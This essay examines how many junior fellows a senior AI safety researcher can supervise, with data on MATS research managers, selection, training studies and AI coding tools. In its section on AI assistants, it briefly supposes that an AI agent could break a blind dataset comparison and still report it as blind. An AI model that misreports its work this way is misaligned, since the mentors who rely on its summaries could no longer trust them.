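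In the 1990s, mentees from big research groups were 30% to 40% less likely to survive in academia than mentees from small ones. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same broad conclusion. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports that version's survival gap as 38% to 48% for the 1980s to 1995. Among mentees who survived, however, those from big groups had more citations and more students than those from small groups.

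Xing and colleagues think the mentor's attention explains much of this. In big groups, the mentees who survived had usually written more papers with their mentor than those who dropped out, but there was no noticeable difference in small groups. Mentees of mentors who published a lot were also less likely to survive. We would expect these patterns if busy mentors with many students concentrated on a few of them, but also if mentors chose to write papers with the students who were already doing best.

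Good supervisors quite possibly attract more students. Xing and colleagues cite earlier work on mathematicians, probably the 2010 study by Malmgren and colleagues, in which mentors with more students also published more. Students presumably prefer successful mentors, who can also pay for more students. This should make big groups look better than they are, so it can't easily explain why fewer of their members stay in academia. Differences between the students could explain it, because those who plan to work in industry may prefer large, well-funded laboratories. Xing and colleagues compared mentees who were similar in many measured ways, but their database doesn't contain career plans. They also adjusted for how much mentees published in their first five years, which the mentor may have influenced.

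The survivors' higher citations are weaker evidence that big groups train people better. Suppose 100 students join small groups and 100 equally able students join big groups, and the best 30 from the small groups and the best 20 from the big groups survive. The 20 will have more citations on average than the 30, even if both kinds of group taught the same things. A more convincing result for big groups, because it counts the dropouts too, is that in chemistry and physics, people from big groups were more likely than people from small groups to train more than five students of their own, despite being less likely to train any.

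For alignment, this could matter more than the average. If most of the value comes from a few exceptional people, as MATS believes, a large group could still be the better choice even if it loses more of its members. But the comparison is loose. A PhD lasts much longer than a fellowship, and a fellow who leaves research for a safety team at a company would count as a dropout in the study, even though the field has gained an engineer. Group size in the study also covers about ten years of graduates, so a group of ten might never have had more than five students at once. Roberta Sinatra, a co-author, told the University of Copenhagen (2025) that universities should balance large groups against support for each mentee, but she didn't suggest a number.

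### Whether any single ratio is supported

There is no good evidence for any single ratio, and the numbers people quote differ partly because some seniors supervise all week and others for a few hours. In the ten-week example, each fellow took 35 to 45 senior hours, or 3.5 to 4.5 hours a week. At that rate, a mentor with one day a week could supervise about two fellows, and a full-time supervisor could take nine to eleven. The 2.6 fellows that prospective mentors asked for are therefore roughly compatible with the five to ten hires per manager. Both numbers could still be too high if much of the work needs careful checking.

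A mentor can make a better estimate than any general ratio by logging all supervision time for a few weeks, including reading and checking, and dividing it by the number of fellows. This gives the average time per fellow but doesn't show the effect of adding one more. To measure that effect, Chen and You suggest assigning juniors at random among suitable mentors, so that some mentors get more juniors than others. MATS could do this easily whenever it has a few spare places and several mentors who want another fellow. It would choose the mentors by lottery, then compare how their existing fellows did with how the fellows of the mentors who weren't chosen did.

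## What research managers can take over

Some of a mentor's work doesn't require a senior researcher. A research manager can notice that a fellow hasn't started the experiment planned last week, find out why the computing budget ran out, and settle an argument between two fellows who share a codebase. The mentor can then spend that time on their own research or, in terms of the span formula, take more fellows. It is less clear how much senior time this frees.

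### How mentors and research managers divide the work

At MATS, the mentor makes the research decisions and the research manager helps with nearly everything else. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months*, a 2026 account by a member of the London team, lists tasks such as holding fellows to their goals, dealing with conflicts, and helping them plan their careers and sleep better.

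Cameron Holmes's *About my Job* describes the routine in the same city in 2025. Holmes meets each fellow for about half an hour a week and spends roughly another hour on follow-up, which varies a lot from week to week. They review progress, set goals and work out what the fellow needs from the mentor. Afterwards, Holmes might comment on a draft, help with a job application or sort out a computing problem.

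A typical division looks something like this:

| Task | Research manager | Mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Asks what the result would be used for and whether the plan fits the time | Judges whether the question is worth asking and can be answered |
| Weekly progress | Agrees goals and follows up on missed ones | Interprets results and suggests what to try next |
| Drafts | Comments on structure and clarity | Checks whether the evidence supports the claims |
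| Conflicts and motivation | Usually deals with them | Steps in when the research arrangement has to change |
| Careers | Helps with applications and practice interviews | Writes references |

The research manager also passes information between the mentor and the fellow. Holmes writes notes for mentors, leaving out anything sensitive, and helps fellows prepare results to show their mentors. One mentor in winter 2023-24 said that small problems and signs of dissatisfaction came up in the manager's meetings, and the mentor could then deal with them at the next meeting. Without the manager's meetings, the mentor would probably have noticed them much later or not at all.

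The title "research manager" can mean quite different jobs. MATS now invites applicants for the role to specialise in theory, engineering, management or communication, and it reports that some research managers have become coauthors of papers they supported. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, research managers in 2023 also hired the fellows and helped find their mentors. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, has affiliates who work without a line manager. CLR's *Open Position* describes the research manager as their main source of regular support, so the role there is closer to replacing a supervisor than assisting one.

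### From optional coaching to research management

In summer 2023, MATS ran a coaching service called Scholar Support, with five coaches for 60 fellows. Fellows could ask for help with planning, productivity or their careers, and 49 of them did. According to MATS, those 49 spent an average of 3.4 hours in coaching meetings over the summer. The coaches didn't usually meet mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches. If both fellows were struggling with the same thing, quite possibly nobody would realise.

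The coaches also kept what they heard strictly confidential, so fellows could talk about problems they were hiding from their mentors. But MATS came to think the policy was wasting useful information, and proposed that coaches summarise fellows' progress for mentors, with the fellows' consent.

It tried this in the autumn 2023 extension with Ethan Perez, a mentor who works at Anthropic. Each of his fellows had a compulsory weekly meeting with a member of MATS staff, who asked four questions:

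- How is the project going?
- What are the main bottlenecks?
- Have your computing needs changed?
- Do you have any feedback for Ethan?

The staff member turned the answers into a weekly report for Perez. Perez said the notes provided "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and wished MATS had started sooner. He is only one enthusiastic mentor, but the benefit is plausible, because asking several fellows what is blocking them takes a mentor most of an afternoon, but reading their answers takes minutes. The report probably saves much less time for a mentor with a single fellow.

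MATS then offered research management to most mentors in winter 2023-24. In the comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, a reader suggested that fellows gradually take over writing the reports, because keeping a mentor informed is an important research skill to learn. Someone replying for MATS agreed that the skill was important but thought fellows had too little time to practise it during the ten weeks, and that the extension might suit it better. Someone who had written reports for Perez said that fellows used to edit them before Perez received them. That seems a sensible compromise, and it also lets the fellow correct misunderstandings.

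### What mentors and fellows gained

At the end of the ten-week winter programme, Rocket and colleagues asked mentors and fellows how many productive hours research management had added, by what percentage it had changed how much people accomplished, and what it was worth in money.

| Reported gain from research management | Mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Productive hours, median | 4 | 10 |
| Productive hours, mean | 8.9 | 21 |
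| Productive hours, total | 130 | 1,200 |
| Increase in amount accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |
| Increase in amount accomplished, mean | 12% | 14% |
| Value, median | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Value, mean | $5,900 | $1,711 |
| Value, total | $88,000 | $95,810 |

About 90% of the extra hours went to fellows, so research managers did more than free mentors' time. Fellows said their managers helped them set goals, make decisions they had been putting off and set up cloud computing. One fellow realised in these meetings that they were almost constantly short of sleep. In the break-even condition, most of this help increases the junior's usable output rather than reducing the senior hours spent on it. Mentors valued their own gains more highly, though, so those gains account for nearly half of the total value.

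The saving in senior time was small. Spread over 63 fellows, 130 hours is about 2 hours each, or nearly 3 if we count only the fellows of the 15 or so mentors who answered and assume those mentors had an average number of fellows. In the ten-week example, each fellow used 35 to 45 senior hours, so research management saved roughly 5% to 8% of that time. This is much less than the 25% per fellow that a mentor with three fellows would have to save to take on a fourth in the same hours.

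Rocket and colleagues argue that research management would let mentors who are already at capacity take on more fellows. The survey gives little support for an increase of even one fellow per mentor. It may understate how much time research managers save mentors, because most of the mentors were new to MATS and had never supervised its fellows without a research manager. Mentors who were closer to their limits might also have handed more work to research managers.

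The fellows' answers are hard to reconcile. A full-time fellow works about 400 hours in ten weeks, so accomplishing 10% more should be worth about 40 hours, but the median fellow reported 10 hours. Some fellows may have counted better decisions in the percentage but not in the hours, and others may have picked a round number. The benefit to fellows is uncertain by a factor of about four.

It's also unclear whether fellows gained more from research managers than from the earlier coaches. Fellows who used coaching in summer 2023 reported a median of 8 extra productive hours and a mean of 22, in a programme that was two weeks shorter. Only about 30 of them seem to have answered, probably including the most satisfied. Still, any evidence that the new arrangement was an improvement is mainly on the mentors' side.

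Mentors liked working with research managers. MATS asked them to rate their manager's support on a scale where 5 meant that time with the manager was about as valuable as whatever else they would have done, and 10 meant at least ten times as valuable. The average was 7.3. Every mentor who answered wanted to continue with a research manager, and all but one wanted to keep the same person.

### Where the $690 hour comes from

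To estimate the value of research management, MATS asked mentors and fellows how large a grant would be worth as much to them as all their meetings with the research manager. It then divided the grant by the hours gained, using only people who had reported some gain. For example, a mentor who gained four hours and named $3,000 would value an hour at $750. The average was $690 an hour for mentors and $160 for fellows.

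This method treats the whole grant as payment for time. But some mentors who gained no hours still gave research management a positive value, so they must have valued something else, such as early warning that a fellow was unhappy. If half of a typical mentor's grant was for such benefits, an hour of the mentor's time is worth $345. In the ten-week example, the $40,800 spent on a fellow would then equal 118 senior hours instead of 59.

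The question also doesn't specify whose benefit to count. A mentor might have considered their own income or what the money could do for their research. Neither is quite the opportunity cost used in the break-even condition.

The figure for fellows is even less reliable. Dividing their total valuation by their total hours gives about $80 an hour, half of what MATS reports, presumably because MATS averaged each person's hourly figure. The same division gives $677 for mentors, so the choice of method makes little difference to their figure. If a fellow's hour is worth $80, a mentor's hour is worth more than eight fellow hours rather than four, and fellows should spend longer trying to solve a problem before interrupting their mentor.

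### Whether research managers were worth their cost

MATS hasn't published the number of research managers it had that winter, so any comparison with their cost needs assumptions:

- There were five managers, the same as the number of coaches the summer before.
- They earned $53 an hour. This is the middle of the $44 to $62 that MATS advertised for winter 2024-25, the closest cohort with published pay.
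- They worked 40 hours a week for ten weeks, with no time counted before or after.
- Insurance, meals and office space added 30% to their pay. This percentage is a guess.

According to the same advertisement, research managers may spend up to 10 to 15 hours a week on other projects, such as selecting applicants. The second column of the table subtracts 15 hours a week for this other work.

| Cost of five managers for ten weeks | All 40 hours a week | Only 25 hours a week |
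|---|---|---|
| Pay | $106,000 | $66,250 |
| Pay plus 30% | $137,800 | $86,125 |

Mentors and fellows together valued research management at about $184,000, more than every version of its cost. The benefit to mentors alone was $88,000, which is less than a manager's full-time pay and only just covers the lower cost with overheads. So the case for research managers that winter depended heavily on their benefit to fellows.

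The total also depends on a few large answers. If all 15 mentors and 56 fellows had given the median answer for their group, the total would have been $101,000, less than the full-time cost. In summer 2023, one fellow valued coaching at $40,000 and confirmed that this wasn't a typo. Such answers may well be honest, since help at the right moment can rescue a project or a career, but a different cohort might not have had any. Some of the value to fellows, such as practice for job interviews, may also not add much to research.

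Research managers have since become more expensive. MATS now offers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley. The bottom of that range is $62.50 an hour for a 40-hour week, slightly above the top of the range two years earlier. Ten weeks at the midpoint costs about $30,000. The winter 2023-24 valuations come to about $2,900 per fellow, so it would take about 10 fellows to cover the manager's pay, or 13 with overheads. At the hour and a half per fellow that Holmes describes, 13 fellows would take about 20 hours a week, not counting meetings with mentors. That seems manageable, although new managers would probably need longer.

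The number of fellows per manager varies in practice. Five coaches for 60 fellows meant 12 each, while Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, wrote in a more recent MATS post that each manager has something like six. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025) describes teams of three or four managers supporting roughly 20 to 64 fellows, which implies 5 to 21 per manager. With six fellows per manager, the old valuations wouldn't cover current pay. But people might value the service more today, partly because mentors' and fellows' time has probably become more valuable too.

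Filan also gives a more favourable estimate, based on fellows saying that research management lets them get 18% more done on average. A manager with six fellows would add 6 × 18%, or about the output of one more fellow. Filan calls it plausible but not obvious that these numbers can be taken at face value. If they can, a research manager adds this output for much less than another fellow would cost. In the ten-week example, the manager costs $30,000, or $39,000 with overheads, while another fellow costs $65,000 to $72,000 including senior time.

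The estimate is much less impressive when converted to hours. Six fellows who each gain 21 hours gain 126 in total, a little under a third of one fellow's working time. Getting that much from an additional fellow would cost roughly $22,000. The manager also saves mentors about 12 hours, worth another $8,500 at $690 an hour. Together, the two gains roughly cover the manager's pay but not the overheads. On these numbers, a programme would get similar value from spending more on a manager or on a fellow. If it had no mentor time left for another fellow, the manager would be the better choice, because a manager adds output without using many senior hours.

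### Would mentors have done the work themselves?

A research manager saves a mentor's time only by doing things the mentor would otherwise have done. MATS therefore asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time with their fellows if asked. Of those who answered, 57% said "probably not", 36% said "probably yes" and 7% said "almost certainly yes". These percentages are consistent with 14 respondents.

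Research management was mostly additional support for fellows of the first eight mentors, but it replaced some of the mentor's support for fellows of the other six. This helps explain why fellows reported so many more hours than mentors did. Fellows' expectations had been similar the previous summer, when 55% thought their mentor would probably or definitely not give them more time if they asked.

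All the mentors who answered agreed that they could have provided at least some of what the research manager did. But only 7% of fellows, about four people, thought their mentor probably or certainly would have stepped in and done it better. Some fellows also wouldn't have asked their mentor for help, and holding a meeting with everyone by default avoids that problem.

Some fellows don't need regular meetings with a research manager. One experienced fellow who worked alone said they didn't need a manager to stay on track and that, apart from help with the research plan, the meetings weren't a great use of time. A programme with few managers could let such fellows meet monthly, or only when they have a problem, and give the time to fellows who are struggling. But some of the fellows who opt out will be stuck without realising it.

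### Judgement and the extra layer

Of the winter mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience, which was the mentors' most common reservation. MATS planned to hire three or four more managers for summer 2024 and said that previous research experience would be a key factor in choosing them.

A manager without such experience can still help with research decisions. Holmes, who was a product manager in financial services for ten years, found that asking about priorities and uncertainties was often useful even without a deep understanding of the project. But the manager can't reliably tell whether a question is hopeless, or whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, so a fellow with a bad question can stay on schedule and still finish the programme without useful results. Holmes also warns that too much support and too little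 criticism early on can lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments.

ERA's experience supports this. Most of its 2023 fellows who answered a survey found mentors considerably more valuable than research managers for discussing the substance of their research. There were exceptions, including some fellows whose managers had profoundly shaped their projects. Some fellows complained that the managers were too junior, though ERA doubted that more senior people would have wanted the job. The programme covered several kinds of existential risk, so its fellows' needs may have differed from those of people running experiments on language models.

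*My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, by a fellow who worked on AI governance, gives a similar account. Weekly conversations with the mentor made a confusing area more concrete, while the fellow talked through execution and time management with the research manager.

If mentors talk to a fellow less because they have the research manager's notes, they lose some chances to spot mistakes that neither the fellow nor the manager recognises. The manager may accurately report that the experiments are on schedule even though they have a serious flaw. Mentors would do better to read the notes before the meeting and spend the whole meeting on the results.

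As the programme grows, research managers need supervision too. MATS's senior research managers meet each manager on their team every week and report to a director on fellows and projects at risk. This helps the organisation spot problems that affect several fellows, but adds meetings. By the time Holmes became a senior research manager, direct work with fellows and mentors took up less than half of the job.

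Fellows may also be less open if more people will hear about their problems. Keeping sensitive matters out of the notes protects the fellow, but the manager must then decide what the mentor needs to know. A fellow's anxiety can probably stay private, but if the fellow has stopped working on the project because of it, the mentor will soon need at least some explanation.

### Finding research managers

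Kidd told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that research management seems to be a substantial bottleneck. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) explains that the job needs some familiarity with AI safety research, strong interpersonal skills and management experience. People who are familiar with the research usually want to do it themselves, and people with the interpersonal skills and management experience often work in fields where they haven't heard of the job.

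How much research knowledge a manager needs is less settled. Kidd says that a manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. According to the post by MATS, being friendly and supportive isn't enough without some technical background, and research managers often have advanced degrees in technical subjects. These views are compatible if a manager needs to be able to follow research but not to lead it. Filan, for example, did a PhD in AI and decided against a research career, but still liked being around researchers.

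Pay is some further evidence that research managers are scarce. The midpoint of MATS's advertised salary range rose by about 40% between winter 2024-25 and the current advertisement, though the duties may also have grown. Other programmes pay less. Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety* offers $100,000 to $145,000 for a job that is 70% research management, with most of the rest spent running the programme. Pivotal Research offered £42,000 a year pro rata for a London job on its winter 2025 fellowship, while MATS now advertises a similar London job at £85,000 or more.

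Some of these jobs are temporary. Pivotal's ran until March 2025, with an option to extend, and MATS's winter 2024-25 position was initially for four months. Short contracts suit programmes that run for part of the year. They could also suit a researcher between jobs, who would see how several research groups work in the time it takes to do one project, but would make little progress on their own research. If the contract went well, the programme might gain a permanent manager.

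The disadvantage of short contracts is turnover. A new manager has to learn how the programme works, what each mentor wants and which fellows play down their problems, and when the manager leaves after three months, the programme loses much of that knowledge. Nearly all the winter mentors wanted to keep their manager, so a programme that relies on short contracts should probably try to rehire the same managers.

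## Choosing and preparing juniors who need less supervision

Research managers saved mentors only two or three hours per fellow in winter 2023-24. A programme might save more by reducing how much help fellows need. It can admit people who already work well alone, teach fellows before their projects start, or rely on AI tools to answer their questions. Each of these also takes someone's time, sometimes a senior researcher's.

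### Hiring people who can already work alone

The employers Teichman interviewed for MATS mostly looked for experienced people who could set a research agenda and contribute straight away. A bad hire would take up supervision time they couldn't spare, so they most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a researcher whose standards they knew. Ordinary academic references were little help, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Interviewees suggested that mentors give each departing fellow a structured evaluation covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. An evaluation might take the mentor an hour, and several employers could use it.

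Hiring this way makes sense for each organisation, but it saves the field less supervision time than it seems to, because someone else has usually supervised these people already. It also excludes able people who have never worked with anyone the employer knows.

### Is it better to reject a strong applicant than to admit a weak one?

Rocket and colleagues say MATS's selection is demanding because mentor time is limited, so MATS would rather lose a strong applicant than admit a weak one, and because most of a cohort's impact comes from its most promising members.

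These two reasons don't fit together very well. Suppose a weak fellow produces nothing, an ordinary fellow produces work worth 100 senior hours, and an exceptional one produces work worth 1,000. All three use the same supervision. Giving a place to a weak applicant instead of an ordinary one loses 100 hours, while giving it to an ordinary applicant instead of an exceptional one loses 900. MATS's preference is right if strong applicants are plentiful and similar, because someone nearly as good will take a rejected applicant's place. If a few applicants are far better than the rest, rejecting one of them loses more than accepting a weak applicant. Such large differences between applicants justify putting a lot of effort into selection, but they don't justify preferring errors in one direction.

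Some mentors would apparently rather leave a place empty than fill it with someone they doubt. For winter 2024-25, MATS wanted 80 fellows but got 77, partly because some mentors took fewer fellows than it had offered them.

### How many people mentors have to assess

MATS accepted 15% of applicants in winter 2023-24 and made offers to only 5.7% for summer 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for the later cohort:

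| Stage, summer 2026 | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' own review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did much of the early screening. It removed applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the rest on research skills, technical skills and other criteria. Mentors saw only applicants who had passed both stages.

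This probably saves a useful amount of senior time. If a mentor needs ten minutes to read an application, reading all 2,203 would take about 2.9 hours per offer, while reading 804 takes about 1.1. If three mentors read each application, the saving rises from just under two hours per offer to about five and a half. These figures exclude the tests and interviews, to which about four people are invited for every offer.

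It's hard to tell how many good applicants the screen removes. MATS reports that when an applicant whom mentors ranked was paired with one they didn't, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time. But mentors never saw most of the low scorers and so couldn't have ranked them, which makes the score look more predictive than it is. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the figure was 68%. The lowest scorers in that group were almost never ranked, so a cut somewhere near the bottom seems safe. But the actual cut removed about 60% of the people who had passed the first screen, and nobody knows how they would have done.

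### Coding tests

A junior who can't program well will bring the mentor many avoidable problems, so a coding test could save supervision time. In winter 2023-24, MATS paid CodeSignal, a testing company, to assess applicants' general programming ability. The budget covered only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take the test. Of the fellows MATS accepted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants.

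The test was a poor guide to how well fellows did. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares scores with mentors' later ratings in the three cohorts from winter 2024-25 to winter 2025-26. In each cohort, applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but the correlations between scores and mentors' ratings were roughly zero (-0.11, -0.18 and 0.02). MATS's summary of its selection analyses recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

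It would be wrong to conclude that programming ability doesn't matter, since only people who were admitted have ratings. People admitted despite low scores probably had other strengths, which can hide a real benefit of programming skill. The test might still be useful for excluding people who can barely code.

A more serious problem for supervision is that the ratings cover domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not how much help the fellow needed. A fellow who used five hours of a mentor's time a week could get the same rating as one who used one. The most relevant part of the applications is probably the reviewers' score for research independence. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that this score looked like a meaningful predictor of mentors' ratings in both cohorts that had it, though these had only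 67 and 55 fellows. MATS could ask mentors to estimate how many hours a week each fellow used, and then check which applicants had needed less.

### Neel Nanda's training phase

Nanda tests people by having them do research. In winter 2023-24, the 30 people he admitted to his training phase spent three weeks watching him do research live, attending his lectures on interpretability, discussing papers, and programming together. He then chose 10 of them, mainly based on their work in a two-week research sprint, done in pairs. The format has changed little since, judging by DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

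A sprint shows things that an application can't, such as whether somebody notices a suspicious result or abandons a bad idea. It also gets some of the early work done. The pairs Nanda accepted continued their sprint projects, so they arrived in Berkeley with a question and some results.

Rocket and colleagues report that 24 trainees in this phase received a stipend of $4,800. If each got the full amount, the stipends came to $115,200, or $11,520 for each of the 10 fellows who continued. At $690 per senior hour, that equals about 17 hours. If Nanda also spent 40 hours on the phase (an invented figure), the total is about 21 senior hours per fellow. Fellows that winter typically had 20 to 30 hours of contact with their mentor over ten weeks, so the training can hardly save 21 hours of supervision per fellow. To justify the expense, it has to produce better research or be worth a lot to the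 people who don't continue. It may well be worth a lot to them, since some people chose to follow the training with no chance of a place.

Selection also takes up applicants' time. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, a listing for an earlier round, requires a research task of 12 to 20 hours. If 200 people applied for about eight places and spent 16 hours each, their work would total 80 working weeks, or ten weeks per place, which is as long as the main programme in autumn 2026. Many applicants presumably learn something from the task, and juniors' hours are worth less than seniors', but a programme that counts only its mentors' time will make its application too long.

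### Good applicants who don't get in

We know very little about the applicants programmes reject. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist, found none that had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or of any other comparison group.

The audit also cites a senior researcher who revisited early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The ratings hardly changed on average, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of 10. The two strongest performers had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If changes of this size are independent and roughly normally distributed, two juniors who start one point apart have about a 30% chance of ending up in the opposite order. A strict cut-off will therefore reject quite a few people who would have done better than some it admits.

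MATS concluded from its own analysis that it can use applications to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". This suggests that once mentors have a group of good candidates, they should stop spending time on selection unless working with the candidates would tell them something new. MATS could even draw lots among the candidates it can't separate, which would do little harm and show what the programme adds. When a commenter on the audit suggested something similar, someone replying for MATS objected that every cohort counts and that slightly worse fellows could greatly reduce its impact. That objection is strong only when mentors can tell which candidates are worse.

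### Training that reduced requests for help

The best evidence that preparation saves senior time comes from a Colombian government agency that carries out investigations and oversight. *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations* (Espinosa and Stanton, 2022) covers 526 frontline workers and 129 managers there. The agency could train only 63 workers, so it chose them by lottery. They received 120 hours of teaching between August and December 2018, mostly on legal analysis, writing and the work of their own division.

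Every week, a separate unit scored how well each employee had met their goals. Managers had their own goals, such as planning investigations, and the unit didn't judge them on their workers' results. Espinosa and Stanton compared scores and email records from April to June 2018 with those from the same months in 2019, four to six months after the training ended.

| Average score out of 100 | Before | After |
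|---|---|---|
| Trained workers | 71.9 | 78.5 |
| Untrained workers | 72.6 | 72.1 |
| Managers | 70.8 | 73.0 |

Trained workers' emails to managers fell by 74%, or by 62% after allowing for a general decline in email. In a later survey, about three quarters of workers said they contacted superiors mainly to ask for help. Trained workers' scores also rose by about 10%, so they were probably solving more problems themselves rather than just overlooking their mistakes.

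The effect on managers is less certain, because the lottery chose only workers and every manager had some contact with trained workers. Espinosa and Stanton compared managers by how much email they had received from those workers before the training. The quarter who had received the most email gained about 5.5 points, while the quarter who had received the least gained almost nothing. A busy spell in 2018 could explain some of the top quarter's gain, since those managers would have had more time the next year anyway. Their cautious estimate is that training the workers raised managers' scores by 1 point on average. Even so, they attribute about 45% of the programme's benefit to the managers' gain, because managers' work is worth more to the agency. Without that gain, the agency would have had to train 1.9 times as many workers for the same result.

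An estimated gain of one point may still be a little high. Trained workers had sent about 12% of the frontline email that managers received, so a 62% drop in their email removed only 7% or 8% of that total. Before the training, managers who got 10% more email scored about 0.9% lower. At that rate, the gain would be roughly half a point. But trained workers also began answering some of their colleagues' questions, which saved managers more time.

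### What a course could do for mentors

A 62% cut in requests for help would be remarkable in alignment. In the cheaper version of the ten-week example, a mentor talks with a fellow for 20 hours, so cutting that by 62% would save about 12 hours, worth around $8,600. But a 120-hour course would take up fellow time worth between $9,600 and $19,200, depending on which estimate we use. The saving in mentor time wouldn't cover that, let alone the cost of teaching.

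A long course looks more worthwhile if we also count the fellow's own output. A 10% rise over ten weeks is worth about 40 hours of the fellow's work, or $3,200 to $6,400, and both benefits would continue through an extension. The course is therefore more likely to be worth its cost for fellows who stay in research for at least six months. For a ten-week project, a few days learning the mentor's tools and methods would probably be a better use of time.

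The agency's workers needed to learn things that somebody already knew. Those who had been trained reported understanding their tasks' requirements and the agency's procedures much better. Courses can teach the equivalent in alignment, such as running experiments on a cluster, choosing a baseline or finding leaked test questions. They are less likely to replace a mentor's judgement of whether a research question is worth asking. The study also counts emails rather than the time spent answering them. If a course removes the questions that are quick to answer and leaves the long ones, the time mentors spend answering will fall by less than the number of questions.

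A general introduction to the field doesn't necessarily help either. MATS used to give incoming fellows a course called Alignment 201. In winter 2023-24 it replaced the course with weekly discussions of AI strategy, because of fellows' feedback and a lack of time. More than half of fellows would have preferred fewer discussions. The discussions may have helped fellows choose a career or a research area, but they probably didn't answer many of the questions fellows took to their mentors each week.

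A course saves senior time only if seniors teach little of it. If a senior teaches 30 people together for 20 hours, each person takes up 40 minutes of senior time, compared with 20 hours each if taught one at a time. A former fellow could often teach the technical parts as well as a senior. The main drawback is that some good people can't take several weeks off work before they have a place, so a programme that requires preparation should probably pay for it.

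### Questions that AI assistants can answer

AI assistants can now answer many of the questions that a course would cover, as they come up. A fellow who can't get a training run to start no longer has to wait two days for a reply, and can usually test the suggested fix by running it. The mentor also avoids an interruption.

Nobody seems to have measured how many questions to mentors this replaces. The share of mentor time saved could be much smaller than the share of questions replaced. Suppose a fellow asks four questions a week, two that take the mentor 10 minutes each and two that take 50. If an assistant answers the two short ones, the mentor gets half as many questions but spends only a sixth less time answering them.

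AI assistants are riskier when the junior can't check the answer. A fellow who asks whether an experiment supports a claim may get a fluent but wrong yes, and so not raise the question with their mentor. An AI agent asked to compare two datasets blind might name the files after the behaviour it is looking for, then report that the comparison was blind. A mentor who sees only the summary won't find the mistake, and checking for it takes time that the assistant was supposed to save.

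### More work to review

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened to open-source software projects when GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, was released in June 2021. Copilot officially supported only five programming languages at first, so the study compared Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with Microsoft-owned projects in other languages, from a year before the release to a year after. The data covered 2,755 projects and 1,699 contributors.

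Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code. Contributors also had to revise each submission slightly more, by 2.4%, before the project accepted it. The effects on people differed greatly with experience:

- Core contributors, the quarter who had been most active beforehand, reviewed 6.5% more submissions and made 19% fewer commits of their own.
- The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and sent in 17.7% more submissions.

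There are several reasons to doubt that reviewing caused most of the fall in core contributors' output, although the result looks like a direct measurement of the problem that worries alignment organisations. Xu and colleagues estimate that a core contributor reviewed about 10 more submissions a year and made 164 fewer commits. To explain the whole fall, each extra review would have had to displace about 16 commits, which seems like far too many. The increase in core contributors' reviewing relative to other contributors was also only weakly significant, and they had no clear relative fall in submissions. Some of them may have been making fewer, larger commits.

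Regression to the mean is another problem, because Xu and colleagues identified core contributors by their activity the year before. It would produce the same pattern whatever tools people had, and the main regression has no separate term for it. Xu and colleagues also couldn't see who was using Copilot. I think the study is reasonable evidence that AI-assisted code needed somewhat more revision, but weak evidence about how much senior output is lost.

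Other evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Song and colleagues, in which Copilot increased contributions but also the time needed to coordinate them, and a 2025 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which developers with access to Copilot spent more of their effort on coding and less on managing projects. In January 2026, the cURL project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports overwhelmed its reviewers and gave them nothing useful. Fellows have more reason than strangers to check what they send, and today's agents are far better than the Copilot of 2021, so we can't tell from the 6.5% or cURL's experience how much checking a mentor now has to do.

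Whether AI tools save mentor time per result depends on how much of the extra work fellows produce with them is usable. In the version of the ten-week example with less supervision, the mentor spends two hours a week talking with the fellow and one hour checking their work. Suppose AI tools cut the talking by a quarter but double the amount to check. The mentor then spends 3.5 hours a week instead of 3. If the fellow also produces twice as much usable work, supervision time per result falls by about 40%. If the extra work is unusable, the mentor spends an extra half hour a week with no increase in usable results.

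AI tools also make selection harder. About 394 applicants for summer 2026 took a test of research taste, and MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* notes that some were marked as having cheated with AI. A polished written answer is now weaker evidence that its author can work alone. Mentors may have to rely more on interviews and trial projects, which take more of their time.

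### Directing AI agents instead of juniors

A senior who doesn't supervise a fellow can now spend those hours directing AI agents. Teichman's interviewees described teams moving towards agents that build entire features on their own, and thought seniors get more out of such agents than juniors do. If so, a senior's time becomes more valuable, and a junior has to produce more to be worth supervising.

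In the ten-week example, a fellow who used 35 senior hours at $690 an hour had to return $64,950 in value to cover the senior's time and the money spent on the fellow. If working with agents raises the value of the senior's hour to $1,500, after paying for computing, the fellow must return $93,300, or 44% more. A fellow who only just met the old standard still meets the new one if agents make the fellow's own work at least 44% more valuable, so the higher standard excludes only juniors who gain too little from the same tools.

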